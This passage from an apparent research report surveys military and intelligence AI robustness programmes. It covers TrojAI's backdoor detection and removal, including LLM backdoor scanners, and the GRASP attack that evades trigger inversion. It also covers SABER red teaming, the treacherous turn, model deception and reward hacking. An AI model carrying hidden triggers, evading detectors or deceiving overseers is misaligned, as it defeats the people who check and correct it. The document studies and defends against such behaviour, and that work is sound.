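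ARMOR changes how the detector is trained rather than trying to find the patch. During training, it blacks out everything outside the labelled cars, so that the detector learns to rely on the cars, and covers parts of the cars with patches of random pixels, so that it learns to cope with partly hidden ones. These patches need no optimisation, so the method takes much less computation than adversarial training. A final phase mixes ordinary images back in, since a detector trained only on blacked-out scenes might learn to report anything that isn't black.

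On ordinary images, the detector's confidence that a car was present stayed above 0.90. Under attack, it was up to 0.32 higher than with the best earlier defences, and the improvement carried over to printed patches. Wang and colleagues tested both transfer attacks and attacks designed with knowledge of the defence. Confidence is a narrower measure than average precision because it does not count false detections, which were a large part of the problem in Armory's overhead test. The main experiments also used a fixed camera above a street. When a drone moves between sites, the altitude, angle and light change, and its operators might need a new set of labelled images for each site.

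## IARPA's programme to detect backdoors in trained models

GARD's poisoning tests assumed a defender who could filter the data before training a model. Intelligence agencies often cannot do this, because they buy a finished model from a vendor, download one from a public repository or adapt one that somebody else trained, and may never see the original data. IARPA designed TrojAI for this situation. Its research teams had to write software that estimates how likely a finished model is to contain a backdoor.

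Guarding the training data instead of checking the trained model would be impractical, according to IARPA's *TrojAI*, because developers increasingly rely on vast public datasets that nobody can monitor. A backdoor may also survive when a developer adapts an existing model to a new use. IARPA's example is a model that tells soldiers from civilians by their clothing. An attacker could train it to classify anyone wearing a military patch as a civilian. A trigger like this patch has to be rare in ordinary use, or people would notice the errors.

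TrojAI started as a two-year effort, according to IARPA's *The IC is Reigning-in Trojan AI Intruders* (2024). In 2022 IARPA extended it to cover more kinds of model and to include removing backdoors. The last contest round was in December 2024. Arm, the International Computer Science Institute, Peraton and SRI International led the research teams, which included several universities. The programme's final report, *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026), gives the fullest account. Kristopher Reese managed the programme, and the research teams wrote the report's descriptions of their own methods.

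### How the contest worked

NIST and its partners trained 19,264 models for the contest, about half of them with backdoors. The models ranged from networks with a few small layers to language models with 9 billion parameters.

In the first rounds, the models identified traffic signs in street photographs, and the trigger was usually a coloured polygon stuck on the sign. A crude backdoor would make the model give the same wrong answer for every sign with a polygon. The testers often made the polygon trigger the backdoor only on one type of sign, in one position or in one colour, by also training the model on other signs that carried the polygon but kept their correct labels. Some triggers were colour filters over the whole image, which defeat any detector that searches for a small patch.

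Later rounds covered text, malware detection, object detection and agents trained by reinforcement learning (trial and error guided by rewards). In one object detection example, the model finds every zebra in a picture except the one with the trigger on it. One agent crossed a grid while avoiding squares of lava, but walked into the lava if it saw five lava squares in the shape of a cross, because the testers had reversed its rewards for that case. This trigger could arise by chance in the ordinary game, so an attacker would not need to tamper with the agent's sensors.

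NIST divided each round's models into a public training set, a hidden test set and, in most rounds, a hidden holdout set. Teams developed a detector on the training set and sent it to NIST in a software container. NIST ran it on the test models, with no internet connection, and posted the score on a public leaderboard. Teams could submit again about every 12 hours, so they could tune a detector to the test set, and the holdout set showed whether they had done so. Hiding the models also kept people from identifying the backdoored ones by hand, since the aim was an automatic tool.

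This gives TrojAI a better public record than GARD. Researchers outside the programme could also enter the contest, but fewer did than Reese and colleagues had hoped.

A detector's answer was a probability p that the model had a backdoor. NIST first scored answers by cross-entropy, where lower is better:

$$\text{cross-entropy} = \begin{cases} -\ln p & \text{if the model has a backdoor} \\ -\ln(1-p) & \text{if it is clean} \end{cases}$$

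A detector that gives every model a 0.5 probability of having a backdoor receives a penalty of 0.69. For a clean model, the penalty is 2.3 if the detector gives a probability of 0.9 and 6.9 if it gives 0.999, although both are the same mistake in practice. Teams therefore spent much of their time adjusting their detectors' confidence, and learned to avoid extreme probabilities.

NIST eventually made ROC-AUC the main measure instead. This is the probability that a detector scores a randomly chosen backdoored model higher than a randomly chosen clean one. Guessing gives 0.5, and a perfect detector gets 1.

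ROC-AUC does not depend on the threshold for rejecting a model, but a buyer has to choose one. Suppose a detector catches 90% of backdoored models and wrongly flags 10% of clean ones. In a contest where half the models have backdoors, 90% of its alarms are correct. If only one model in a thousand has a backdoor, fewer than 1% are correct, so a detector that scores well in the contest can still raise mostly false alarms in use.

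### Looking for traces in the parameters

Training a backdoor into a model changes its parameters, also called weights. Weight analysis tries to recognise these changes without running the model:

1. For each layer of the network, the software computes statistics of the weights, such as their average, spread and extremes. It may add singular values, which summarise the structure of a table of weights.
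2. It does the same for many models already known to be clean or backdoored.
3. It trains an ordinary classifier to tell the two groups apart by these statistics.
4. It computes the statistics of the suspect model, and the classifier returns a probability.

A simpler version from the University of California San Diego adds up the weights for each class in the last layer of an image classifier and checks whether one total stands out. A backdoor should leave a trace there because the classifier has to choose the backdoor's target class for any image that contains the trigger, while most classes only need to respond to the features of their own images. The target class therefore tends to accumulate large positive weights. This works for triggers that affect every class, but the contest included many that affected only one.

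Weight analysis can be fast. The International Computer Science Institute's method took about ten minutes to evaluate all the models in some rounds with small networks, though one object detection round took 34 hours.

Neurons in a layer can swap positions without changing the model's output, as long as their connections move with them. This makes it hard to compare models weight by weight, because the 500th weight in one may not correspond to the 500th in another. Sorting the weights by size before comparing them removes this problem. On a set of handwritten-digit classifiers from another contest, sorting raised ROC-AUC from 0.54 to 0.87.

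Sorting can also make detection less accurate. Many later TrojAI models were adapted from the same public model, so their neurons still matched. For one group of these, sorting lowered ROC-AUC from 1.0 to 0.80 because it discarded the weights' positions. Subtracting the public model's weights and examining what had changed worked better. A buyer can do this only if they know which model the supplier started from and that model is clean.

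The method becomes less reliable as models grow. A large network has more room for a backdoor made of many tiny changes rather than a few conspicuous ones, especially when the network is much larger than its task requires. Larger models also yield more statistics, so the classifier needs more examples to learn which ones matter.

### Searching for the trigger

Trigger inversion works backwards from the misbehaviour to the trigger. For an image classifier, the basic procedure is:

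1. Take some ordinary images and choose a class that might be the attacker's target.
2. Start with an arbitrary pattern and use the model's gradients to alter it until the model puts nearly all the images in that class. Keep the pattern as small as possible.
3. Repeat this for the other classes.
4. If a small pattern works reliably on many images, report a backdoor.

This is almost the same computation that designs an adversarial patch, so it can find harmful patterns in clean models too. Purdue University's Ex-Ray tries to filter these out. It first identifies which internal features distinguish the two classes in ordinary images. If the pattern changes mostly the same features, Ex-Ray treats it as natural. For example, a pattern that draws one person's nose on another's face would not be evidence of tampering.

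Searching every class is slow. Another Purdue method, K-Arm, mostly searches the classes where the pattern is shrinking fastest. This cut scanning time by 62% to 99% compared with two earlier scanners. Object detectors take even longer to scan, because the software also has to consider many possible boxes. Existing scanners took an average of 50 hours per model in a round where the limit was ten minutes. Purdue's ODSCAN focused on the most promising boxes and finished in a few hundred seconds.

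Text poses a different problem because a word cannot be changed slightly, as a pixel can. PICCOLO, also from Purdue, replaces the unknown trigger word with a probability for each word in the vocabulary, and the search can adjust these probabilities gradually. PICCOLO then tests whether the model is unusually sensitive to any of the most likely words, so it does not have to recover the exact trigger.

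Purdue's BAIT checks large language models for backdoors by searching for the attacker's intended response instead of the trigger. A model trained to give a fixed response learns to predict each word from the words before it. BAIT tries every item in the vocabulary as the first word and lets the model continue. If the model continues with suspiciously high certainty across many unrelated prompts, BAIT reports a backdoor. In Purdue's own tests on 125 language models, BAIT's average ROC-AUC was 0.98, against 0.61 for older methods.

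The table gives the best ROC-AUC that Reese and colleagues list for each approach in selected rounds. The scores may not all come from the same test models, so small differences mean little.

| Round | Task | Weight analysis | Trigger inversion |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2020 | image classification | not listed | 0.91 |
| February 2021 | image classification | not listed | 0.93 |
| March 2021 | judging the sentiment of text | not listed | 0.95 |
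| August 2022 | object detection | 0.96 | 0.96 |
| September 2022 | image classification | 0.99 | 0.86 |
| February 2023 | object detection | 0.75 | 0.93 |
| July 2023 | agent avoiding lava | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| August 2023 | agent avoiding randomly placed lava | 0.95 | 1.00 |
| August 2023 | answering questions about a text | 0.97 | not listed |
| February 2024 | detecting malicious network traffic | 0.72 | 0.71 |
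| April 2024 | large language models | not listed | 1.00 |

The first of the two object detection rounds used one dataset and two network designs, which suited a classifier trained on weight statistics. The second used several datasets and more designs. Weight analysis did much worse in that round, but ODSCAN still scored 0.93.

SRI got its perfect scores for the lava agents by measuring how strongly each part of the scene influenced the agent's choices. Nearby lava counted against stepping forward in a clean agent but not in a backdoored one. This was not trigger inversion in the strict sense. The method needed no guess about the trigger, and it worked on both the first lava game and the second without adjustment.

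### Where detection broke down

The perfect score for language models is less impressive than it looks because the hidden test set had only 12 models, whose backdoors were fixed phrases that produced fixed responses. The testers found these backdoors too easy. For example, a model with the trigger "mercury laboratory thermometer" would output the last two words whenever it was given the first. For a later round, they trained models to answer a question correctly and then switch to an advertisement for an invented product, worded differently each time.

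Detectors that find reliable backdoors can do poorly on weaker ones, which matters because an attacker who can try the trigger repeatedly may accept a backdoor that works half the time. The backdoors in the April 2024 models worked more than 95% of the time. The Software Engineering Institute, one of the testing partners, ran the four detectors with perfect scores on 12 models whose backdoors worked less often. The results varied widely, and the worst detector did about as well as guessing. Detectors for the August 2023 question-answering models did much better, losing a median of less than 0.05 in ROC-AUC.

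NIST also ran detectors from three image classification rounds on the other rounds' models. Most of those that did well in their own round did much worse on the others, even though the task was the same. Detectors from one team, which included Purdue, generalised better from round to round. Adapting detectors from images to text took far more work because the data and model structures are so different.

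Within a round, many detectors did better on the public models than on the hidden ones. But they did about as well on the holdout set as on the test set, so the teams had not learned the hidden answers through repeated submissions. The leaderboard scores are therefore a fairly trustworthy measure of performance on models like those in the round.

Combining detectors improved results. In one image round, a combination of 17 detectors from three teams had a cross-entropy of 0.148, while combinations of a single team's detectors were about 0.08 to 0.23 worse. This supports paying several teams to work on the same problem.

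None of these tests included an attacker who adapted to the detectors. TrojAI researchers at Indiana University developed such an attack, GRASP, which trains a backdoor so that a gradient-based search is less likely to find it. GRASP evaded trigger inversion without weakening the backdoor. GARD's rule against new attacks would have made this work hard to fund.

Reese and colleagues conclude that large language models make traditional detection "obsolete and computationally infeasible" and call them a security crisis. They point to the enormous number of possible inputs and to triggers that are no longer fixed words. In one experiment they describe, the trigger was any text about a chosen subject, such as computer science, so there was no specific word to search for.

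BAIT and a method from SRI found every backdoor in the April 2024 test set, so "obsolete" is too strong a summary of the programme's own results. But those results concern small models with simple backdoors. The programme did not test larger frontier models, advanced reasoning models or agents built on language models. The warning is a reasonable forecast for such systems, though TrojAI produced no measurements to support it.

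The Software Engineering Institute got a more promising result by monitoring a language model as it runs. It trained simple classifiers, called linear probes, to recognise from the model's internal activity when a backdoor was active. For half of the backdoors, the probes achieved a ROC-AUC of 0.993 or more, usually within the first few layers. However, the researchers already knew each trigger and used it to train the probe. A buyer who suspects an unknown backdoor has no examples of the trigger to train on.

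Nobody yet knows how often buyers would need these tools. Reese and colleagues say that hidden triggers are not currently appearing in the wild, and that TrojAI's detectors found no coordinated attack among models in public repositories. Given the detectors' limits, this result is only weak evidence that the repositories are free of backdoors.

### Removing a backdoor

Detection leaves the owner with a model that may have cost a great deal to train. IARPA therefore added contests in which teams had to remove a backdoor, or stop it from working, without spoiling the model. NIST scored them by fidelity:

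$$\text{fidelity} = \frac{\text{ASR}_{\text{before}} - \text{ASR}_{\text{after}}}{\text{ASR}_{\text{before}}} \times \frac{\text{accuracy}_{\text{after}}}{\text{accuracy}_{\text{before}}}$$

The attack success rate (ASR) is the share of inputs with the trigger on which the backdoor works. A perfect repair scores 1. For language models, a general knowledge test replaced accuracy. Clean models were also scored, with the first factor set at 1, so their scores measured only the damage done by unnecessary repair.

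One method, Selective Amnesia, retrains the model on clean examples with random labels, which removes both the backdoor and the model's ability to do its task. It then restores that ability with a small number of correctly labelled examples. Reese also spoke well of distillation, in which a smaller model learns to imitate the original. In SIGNAL Media's *Intelligence Community AI Cybersecurity Program Achieves 'Massive Scientific Impact'*, he called it "a pretty reliable mitigation" for some triggers.

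SRI achieved the best image result in the final report without changing the model's weights. It trained a second network to compare the model's internal activity on each new image with its activity on 300 reference images, and to correct the new activity where necessary. The method's fidelity was 0.94 or 0.97 (the report gives both figures), compared with 0.52 for a method that deleted some of the weights. But SRI had trained the second network on a large set of similar models with known backdoors.

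Language models were much harder to repair. On a leaderboard from late 2024, the best entry had a fidelity of 0.52, and the backdoors still worked 66% of the time. The published averages imply that the backdoors had worked about 80% of the time before repair, and that 9 of the 21 test models were clean. If so, a method that changed nothing would have scored about 0.43, only modestly below the best entry, because it would have received a perfect score on every clean model.

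Despite a high score, a backdoor may still work, though less often, or the tests may have missed a second trigger. Reese and colleagues call complete removal an unsolved scientific problem and advise organisations to combine safeguards, including checking where a model came from and monitoring it while it runs. Reese told SIGNAL Media that he would like an independent laboratory to certify models before the government buys them, much as Underwriters Laboratories does for electrical goods.

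### Natural Trojans

Detectors also flagged some clean models. A model can learn a misleading shortcut from ordinary data, such as associating cows with grass, and may then give a wrong answer when the background changes. TrojAI's researchers called such weaknesses natural Trojans, though some preferred "natural vulnerabilities" because nobody had planted them. They matter to the choice between the security and alignment framings because they exist even without an attacker.

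The Johns Hopkins University Applied Physics Laboratory, another testing partner, gave the hypothetical example of a model that identifies buildings in aerial photographs. Schools often have football pitches and military bases seldom do, so the model may learn to treat a pitch as a sign of a school. An army that discovered this could build a pitch on its base to make the model mistake it for a school, without access to the model or its training data.

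The laboratory looked for clean models that at least half of the teams' best detectors had wrongly classified as backdoored. In most rounds, these made up between 4% and 14% of the clean models. In some rounds, the misclassified models had undergone stronger adversarial training than the other clean models. Adversarial training, a standard defence against evasion attacks, may therefore make a clean model look backdoored, although the laboratory did not establish the cause or confirm that the misclassified models had real weaknesses.

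It then tried to create trigger-like patches for the traffic sign models from September 2022. Large patches fooled both clean and backdoored models. Small patches on the sign itself, which resembled the planted triggers, were more informative. In backdoored models, the search sometimes rediscovered the planted trigger by accident. Excluding those cases, no small patch worked more than 80% of the time, whereas the planted triggers almost always worked. Natural weaknesses existed but were less reliable than planted triggers, so the distinction between clean and backdoored models held up in the contest.

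The laboratory also proposed a way to find natural weaknesses without designing a patch. It trained a model on a collection of more than a million satellite images of about 60 kinds of place. For each kind, it compared the model's error rate under two conditions, such as images taken at different times of day:

$$z = \frac{p_1 - p_2}{\sqrt{p\,(1-p)\left(\frac{1}{n_1}+\frac{1}{n_2}\right)}}$$

Here p₁ and p₂ are the two error rates, n₁ and n₂ the numbers of images, and p the error rate for both groups together. A z far from zero means chance is unlikely to explain the difference. For military facilities, comparing images taken between 8 and 9 o'clock with those from the rest of the day gave a z of −14.3.

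That result is easy to overrate. With enough images, even a small difference in error rates produces a large z, and the researchers reported the most extreme result from many possible time windows. They also assumed that the time of day was unrelated to anything else that might affect the model, such as the region the satellite was passing over. The method can suggest where to look, but it does not show that an enemy could exploit the time a photograph was taken.

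Reese and colleagues infer from the work on natural Trojans that some of the programme's methods "can help find and fix AI safety flaws". The claim about finding flaws has some support, because searches for triggers do turn up patterns that make clean models fail. There is less evidence that the methods can fix such flaws, since the removal contests measured success against planted backdoors. The laboratory also left for future work the question of whether detectors' false alarms point to natural weaknesses.

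The testers also looked for a more worrying kind of flaw, which the philosopher Nick Bostrom named the treacherous turn. A system behaves well while people can stop it, then pursues other ends once they can't. The testers put agents in simple games with a simulated observer and set the rewards so that agents would gain more reward by behaving this way. No agent learned the behaviour on its own. The testers could easily train it in with the methods they used for other backdoors, but this gave no evidence about how it might arise naturally. Agents this simple may also be incapable of the planning that Bostrom had in mind.

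## What followed GARD, from shared tools to battlefield red teams

GARD wound down in fiscal 2024. In March 2024, Turek said DARPA had provided tools from the programme to the Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO), which the Pentagon had set up in 2022 to speed up its adoption of AI. DefenseScoop reported that he called the office a "natural transition partner" because it could distribute the tools across the department, which could then customise them.

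The GARD software in CDAO's public plans is for testing. CDAO's *Test and Evaluation of AI Enabled Capabilities* (2024) lists Armory and ART, the IBM library that GARD paid to extend. ART includes some standard defences, but CDAO lists no defence from GARD's research teams.

### JATIC and HEART

CDAO put both tools into its Joint AI Test Infrastructure Capability (JATIC), which develops testing software for the whole department. It had set out its vision for JATIC in *Test & Evaluation of AI Capabilities* (August 2022). Until then, individual military programmes had been building their own test tools, with little assurance that these would work together, according to *CDAO JATIC* by Kitware, a software company that develops tools for the programme.

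CDAO distinguishes four levels of testing, from lowest to highest: the model by itself, the model inside a larger system, that system in the hands of its users, and the system on realistic missions against realistic adversaries. In February 2024, JATIC covered only the lowest level, starting with models that classify images or detect objects. Two of its 11 tools were specifically for adversarial attacks. Others looked for labeling errors or simulated ordinary image disturbances, which GARD had excluded from its scope.

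IBM built the Hardened Extension of the Adversarial Robustness Toolbox (HEART) for JATIC. HEART is mainly a selection of ART's existing methods, packaged to be easier for military testers to use. IBM's *Introduction to HEART* sorts the methods by whether an attacker could carry them out physically, what kind of change they make, and whether they are white-box or black-box. HEART uses the same data formats as other JATIC tools and has a graphical interface for testers who write little code.

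CDAO wanted testers without AI expertise to reach "an ~80-90% solution". HEART suits that goal because it lets them quickly discover that a model is weak, but showing that a defended model is strong still takes a specialist and an adaptive attack.

IBM and Two Six Technologies, which developed Armory, both have JATIC contracts whose numbers date from fiscal 2023, so the handover was under way before Turek spoke about it. It also went further than many DARPA transitions, because another office paid for more development.

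### How active the software is now

Two Six Technologies began JATIC's version of Armory in 2023 as a direct copy of GARD's. It first kept the copy on a closed server because CDAO had not decided how JATIC should handle open-source software. The company's *Armory open-source strategy* proposed making the public copy the authoritative one and keeping only internal planning notes on JATIC's server. The new version, armory-library, replaced GARD's for everyone outside the programme.

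GARD's Armory ran each test in a sealed container. The new version is a library that testers call from their own programs. This makes it easier to combine with other software, but testers must keep the test conditions constant themselves. The library also does less than the original. According to Ecosyste.ms' *armory-library*, it specialises in evasion attacks, with poisoning attacks planned.

| Software | Latest activity on record | Public use |
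|---|---|---|
| GARD's Armory | last code change January 2024 | 227 downloads a month in mid-2025 |
| armory-library | last release June 2024, last code change July 2025 | 61 downloads a month in mid-2025 |
| HEART | version 0.7.0, July 2025 | no figure |
| ART | version 1.20.1, July 2025 | about 6,000 GitHub users have starred it |

In mid-2025, the retired Armory still had almost four times as many downloads as its replacement, armory-library, according to Ecosyste.ms' *armory-testbed*. Three people had made 73 changes to armory-library's code in the preceding year. depscope's *armory-library* still lists the June 2024 release as the latest, with three downloads a week. HEART was more active, with 12 releases between April 2024 and July 2025, according to piwheels' *heart-library* (2025).

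These figures suggest that armory-library has attracted little interest outside the military, although GARD published Armory to build a wider community of testers. They don't measure use inside the Pentagon, where testers can get the tools from JATIC's own server, and the public download counts include automated downloads.

ART is far more popular than either version of Armory, but its latest version in March 2026 was still 1.20.1, according to Cankurt (2026), in *Adversarial Robustness Toolbox (ART)*. releasealert.dev's *Trusted-AI/adversarial-robustness-toolbox* lists three critical security flaws in ART up to that version. One lets an attacker hide a program in a model file, and the program runs on the tester's computer when ART loads the model. The flaws are in a component for Kubeflow, a system that manages machine learning jobs, so they probably don't affect testers who use only ART's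 attacks. They are still a concern because ART's users may be testing models they don't trust.

### Why DARPA wanted tests outside the laboratory

When GARD's first tools came out, Air & Space Forces Magazine reported that a related programme would address the military more specifically. Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER) fits that description, although DARPA did not solicit proposals for it until March 2025. SABER aims to build a red team for military systems that use AI. A red team is a group authorised to attack a system to find its weaknesses.

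In its 2025 solicitation, *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER)*, DARPA criticised earlier research for assuming that attackers had too much knowledge and control. Researchers often assumed that the attacker knew a model's weights and could edit its input exactly. On a battlefield, the attacker first has to get access to the system. The light and weather change, the target and camera move, and a pattern that worked on a screen may not work once printed.

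On its *SABER* programme page, DARPA concluded that attacks on AI had "not been practically demonstrated in operational settings". This is compatible with researchers' many physical experiments. APRICOT's printed patches, for example, were placed in public but were not tested against a working military system. Zheng and colleagues later found that printed patches lose much of their effect with distance and in bright light, which supports DARPA's doubts about laboratory results.

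DARPA treated earlier results as an upper bound on the harm attacks could do, and left open whether real attacks would do that much. SABER's findings could therefore be reassuring. DARPA also worried that the earlier results might make the Pentagon less willing to adopt AI.

Nathaniel Bastian (2025), the Army lieutenant colonel who manages SABER for DARPA, told bidders in a presentation that "Operational AI red-teaming does not exist". In the solicitation, DARPA said only that there was no well-developed capability. CDAO had included red teaming in its plans by 2022, and the highest of its four levels of testing is much like operational red teaming. Bastian complained that the military lacked the tools, procedures, test sites and qualified people to do it.

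Outsiders cannot check either claim against classified work, and a country that had successfully attacked an enemy's AI would have good reason to keep it secret.

### A ground vehicle and a drone

SABER consists of two nine-month exercises. In the first, an autonomous ground vehicle drives towards a destination while the red team tries to reduce its average speed. In the second, small helicopter-like drones carry out missions such as reconnaissance or strikes, and the red team tries to make the missions fail. Existing DARPA and government research projects supply the vehicle and drones. DARPA is interested in systems that the military could deploy within one to three years.

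The red team can combine four kinds of method:

- Physical methods change the surroundings that the sensors observe.
- Adversarial AI methods exploit weaknesses in the model, as in GARD.
- Cyber methods give access to the system's data or models, or alter them.
- Electronic warfare interferes with the sensors or their signals.

Bastian told bidders that no earlier work had combined all four. One method can enable another, as when information from a computer intrusion helps the team design a physical attack. Unlike GARD, SABER covers general cyber security where it affects the AI. Taking over the vehicle's steering directly does not count, because that would also work on a vehicle without AI.

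The ground vehicle probably has cameras, thermal sensors, satellite positioning, radar and lidar, which measures distance with laser light. The drone probably has only cameras and thermal sensors, but can approach from any direction. Bastian argued that methods that work on systems this different should also apply to new ones, though two examples are a small basis for that conclusion.

DARPA said in the solicitation that the red team would get no passwords or model weights in advance. Its *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER) Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ)* (2025) added that DARPA would experiment with several levels of access, from white-box to practically none. Varying access could show how much an attack's success depends on inside knowledge, which a purely white-box test cannot show.

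DARPA chose models that interpret data, such as object detectors, for SABER because it expected them to be common in military systems soon. The programme excludes language models and other generative AI, so it will provide no evidence about military software built on language models.

### Scoring the attackers

SABER's score measures how effective the red team is:

$$R = \frac{1}{w_P P + w_T T + w_C C}$$

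P is the share of normal performance that the system keeps under attack, T is the time the attack takes to prepare and deliver, and C is the attack's cost. DARPA scales T and C to between 0 and 1. The weights add up to 1 and reflect how much each quantity matters in a given exercise. A high R means that the red team did a lot of damage quickly and cheaply.

Each exercise has four experiments of about a week. In the first, the team uses only existing methods to set a baseline. DARPA expects R to be 10% above the baseline in the second experiment, 20% in the third and 40% in the fourth.

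Suppose the ground vehicle normally averages 20 km/h and the first attack slows it to 16 km/h, so P is 0.8. Let T and C both be 0.6, with weights of 0.5 for performance and 0.25 each for time and cost. DARPA has not published its weights, so these are illustrative. The baseline R is 1/0.70, or 1.43, and a 40% rise would take it to 2.

| | P | T | C | Weighted sum | R |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.70 | 1.43 |
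| More damage, same time and cost | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.50 | 2.00 |
| Same damage, less time and cost | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.50 | 2.00 |
| No attack | 1.0 | 0 | 0 | 0.50 | 2.00 |

The red team could reach the goal either by slowing the vehicle to 8 km/h or by cutting the attack's time and cost by two thirds without slowing the vehicle any further. Either improvement would help an enemy, the second because a cheaper attack is easier to repeat.

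The last row shows a flaw in the formula. With these weights, doing nothing meets the goal because it takes no time and costs nothing. A weight above 0.5 on performance would fix the problem in this example. DARPA could also require a minimum amount of damage. Bastian's slides include a "feasibility boundary" that might serve this purpose, but they do not define it.

The slides also call 1/R a proxy for security risk, which seems backwards. 1/R is high when the system keeps working and attacks are slow and expensive, so a high value means low risk.

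As with GARD's DIBD, the target depends on the baseline, so a weak first experiment makes a 40% rise easier to achieve. If R barely rises, the system may be robust or the red team may have run out of ideas. The Pentagon could not tell which from R alone and would need to know in detail what the team tried.

SABER separates testers from performers less strictly than GARD did. A government team designs the exercises, helps carry out the attacks and evaluates the results. DARPA applies R to the whole red team, including this government team. The evaluators therefore have a stake in the red team's success, although the teams supplying the vehicle and drones could notice an exaggerated result.

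### The 2026 contracts

DARPA received 51 bids for SABER, according to HigherGov (2026). Three awards are public.

| Company | Award | Public description of its work |
|---|---|---|
| Lockheed Martin | $4.7 million | none |
| BAE Systems | $3.9 million | techniques and tools for assessing battlefield AI |
| Kitware | $4 million | physical attacks and software for evaluating systems |

The figures for the first two come from BidPulsar and Military & Aerospace Electronics' *BAE Systems to help defend military artificial intelligence (AI) from data poisoning* (2026). Kitware (2026) announced its award in May. Its partner is Scientific Systems Company, which specialises in autonomous systems.

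The awards total $12.6 million over two years. Each company receives about $2 million a year, more than twice what the University of Maryland received annually under GARD. The total excludes spending on the government team and the systems under test, and DARPA may have made other awards.

DARPA had planned to start in November 2025, but the Lockheed Martin and BAE Systems contracts began on 1 February 2026 and run until the end of January 2028. Counting from February, the ground vehicle exercise was due to start in June 2026 under the solicitation's schedule, and three of its four experiments should have taken place by early December. Neither DARPA nor the companies had announced any results by then. Given the programme's secrecy, the lack of announcements does not suggest that the experiments failed.

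### From open defences to restricted attacks

SABER reversed several of GARD's basic choices.

| | GARD | SABER |
|---|---|---|
| Product | defences against many kinds of attack | methods of attack and a toolkit for red teams |
| What the teams test | models trained on public or simulated data | an autonomous vehicle and drones |
| New attacks | not allowed | a main purpose |
| Participants | foreign organisations could take part | US organisations only |
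| Publication | DARPA expected no restrictions | only with DARPA's permission |
| Length | 48 months | 24 months |

DARPA said in its answers to bidders that SABER "is not interested in defense". The red team will share what it learns with the teams whose systems it attacks, but the programme does not cover making those systems more robust, which will need funding from elsewhere. Kitware promises techniques "to protect against" attacks in the opening summary of its announcement, but the work it then describes is developing attacks and evaluation software.

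There is a good case for the change. SABER's tests can show whether a particular military system is vulnerable, which GARD's could not. Its red team can also study one system for months and improve its attack after each experiment. That is closer to the work that broke the thirteen defences than running one attack against many models. SABER also takes account of time and cost, which GARD's main scores left out.

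SABER partly answers Gilmer and colleagues' call for researchers to base their threat models on real systems. But it does not address their simplest objection, that an enemy may have easier options than attacking the AI. An enemy could stop a drone by jamming its radio link or shooting it down, or stop a vehicle by digging a ditch. SABER counts only attacks that work through the AI, so R cannot show whether an enemy would do better to use one of these other methods. The Pentagon could make that comparison itself if it had time and cost figures for them.

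The secrecy follows from testing real systems. A published account of how to stop a military vehicle would help an enemy until someone fixed the weakness, and perhaps afterwards if similar vehicles shared it. DARPA expects the work to range from unclassified to Secret, and everyone at the exercises needs a Secret clearance. DARPA thought teams could do much of the work between exercises in unclassified settings, but they still need permission to publish it.

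These rules exclude many of the people who did GARD's research. IBM's team in Ireland could not take part. Foreign students at American universities can work on SABER only if they are US persons, a category that includes permanent residents. Their universities must also keep non-citizens away from the classified parts. Academics who depend on publishing have less reason to join a programme in which DARPA can block publication.

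Openness was central to GARD. Draper, who took cryptography as his model, wanted a community built on "the open exchange of ideas, tools, and technologies" (DARPA, 2021). Segment and Complete's developers published their method, which allowed outside researchers to later find patches that defeated it. Nobody outside SABER can check its red team's work in this way, and civilian developers may never hear of a weakness that their own vehicles share.

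Bastian plans to give the toolkit to recipients including the Pentagon's office for operational testing, an Army organisation that provides simulated threats for tests and training, and US Cyber Command. The first two would use it to examine American systems. Cyber Command also attacks foreign systems, and when a bidder asked about ways to attack adversaries' AI-enabled drones, DARPA replied that these were "certainly within scope". If the red team finds a weakness that American and enemy drones share, the Pentagon will have a reason to keep it secret even after fixing its own drones.

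## How the security and alignment accounts of robustness differ

DARPA used "deception" in GARD's name to mean an outsider deceiving a model, but alignment researchers also use the word for something a model might do to people. In *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety*, Hendrycks, Carlini and colleagues (2021) warned that an advanced model might learn to mislead the people who judge its work because doing so earns more approval. They compared this with Volkswagen, which designed cars to cheat on emissions tests.

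In the security account an attacker targets the model, whereas in the alignment account the model itself is the source of the harm, and this changes what a defender can trust. A GARD team could treat everything inside the model as reliable evidence. For example, a disagreement between two sensors was a clue to the attack. Someone who suspects the model itself can't rely on its explanations of its own behaviour and has to check that behaviour by other means.

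*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025) bases Google DeepMind's safety plans on a division between misuse, in which "the user is an adversary", and misalignment, in which "the AI is an adversary". It defines misalignment as harm, including deception, that an AI system knowingly causes against its developer's intent. The paper uses "knowingly" broadly enough to cover a bias that training has instilled in the model.

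### How the alignment agendas treated robustness

*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) is about accidents, meaning unintended and harmful behaviour that results from poor design. It treats robustness mainly as the problem of distributional shift, where a model operates in conditions unlike those of its training. For example, a cleaning robot that had learned to use harsh chemicals on factory floors could do a lot of damage in an office. Amodei and colleagues wanted a model to perform well in new conditions most of the time, and to detect when it was performing badly.

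None of this required an attacker. Amodei and colleagues listed security as a related topic, alongside privacy and fairness, and gave it one line.

Five years later, Hendrycks and colleagues divided the field into robustness, monitoring, alignment and "systemic safety", which concerns the wider setting in which people use AI. Robustness now covered attackers as well as rare events such as a sudden market crash. Alignment was the separate problem of choosing the right objective and getting a model to pursue it. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) compares the two agendas and describes the later one's definition of safety as wider.

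The change may partly reflect who worked on the agendas. Jacob Steinhardt and John Schulman worked on both, and Nicholas Carlini joined them for the second. Carlini had co-written the guide to testing defences and helped break the thirteen defences.

### Reward hacking as an attack without an attacker

The two framings share some mathematics. Many AI systems learn by trial and error from a reward, a number that stands for how well they have done. Let R(a) be how much the developers would really like a behaviour a, and R̂(a) the reward the system receives for it. Training pushes the system towards the behaviour with the highest reward:

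$$\hat a = \arg\max_a \hat R(a)$$

The developers' loss is R(a\*) − R(â), where a\* is the behaviour they would like best. This loss is small if R̂ is accurate for every behaviour the search reaches. But a search for high rewards also tends to find behaviour whose reward R̂ overestimates, which researchers call reward hacking.

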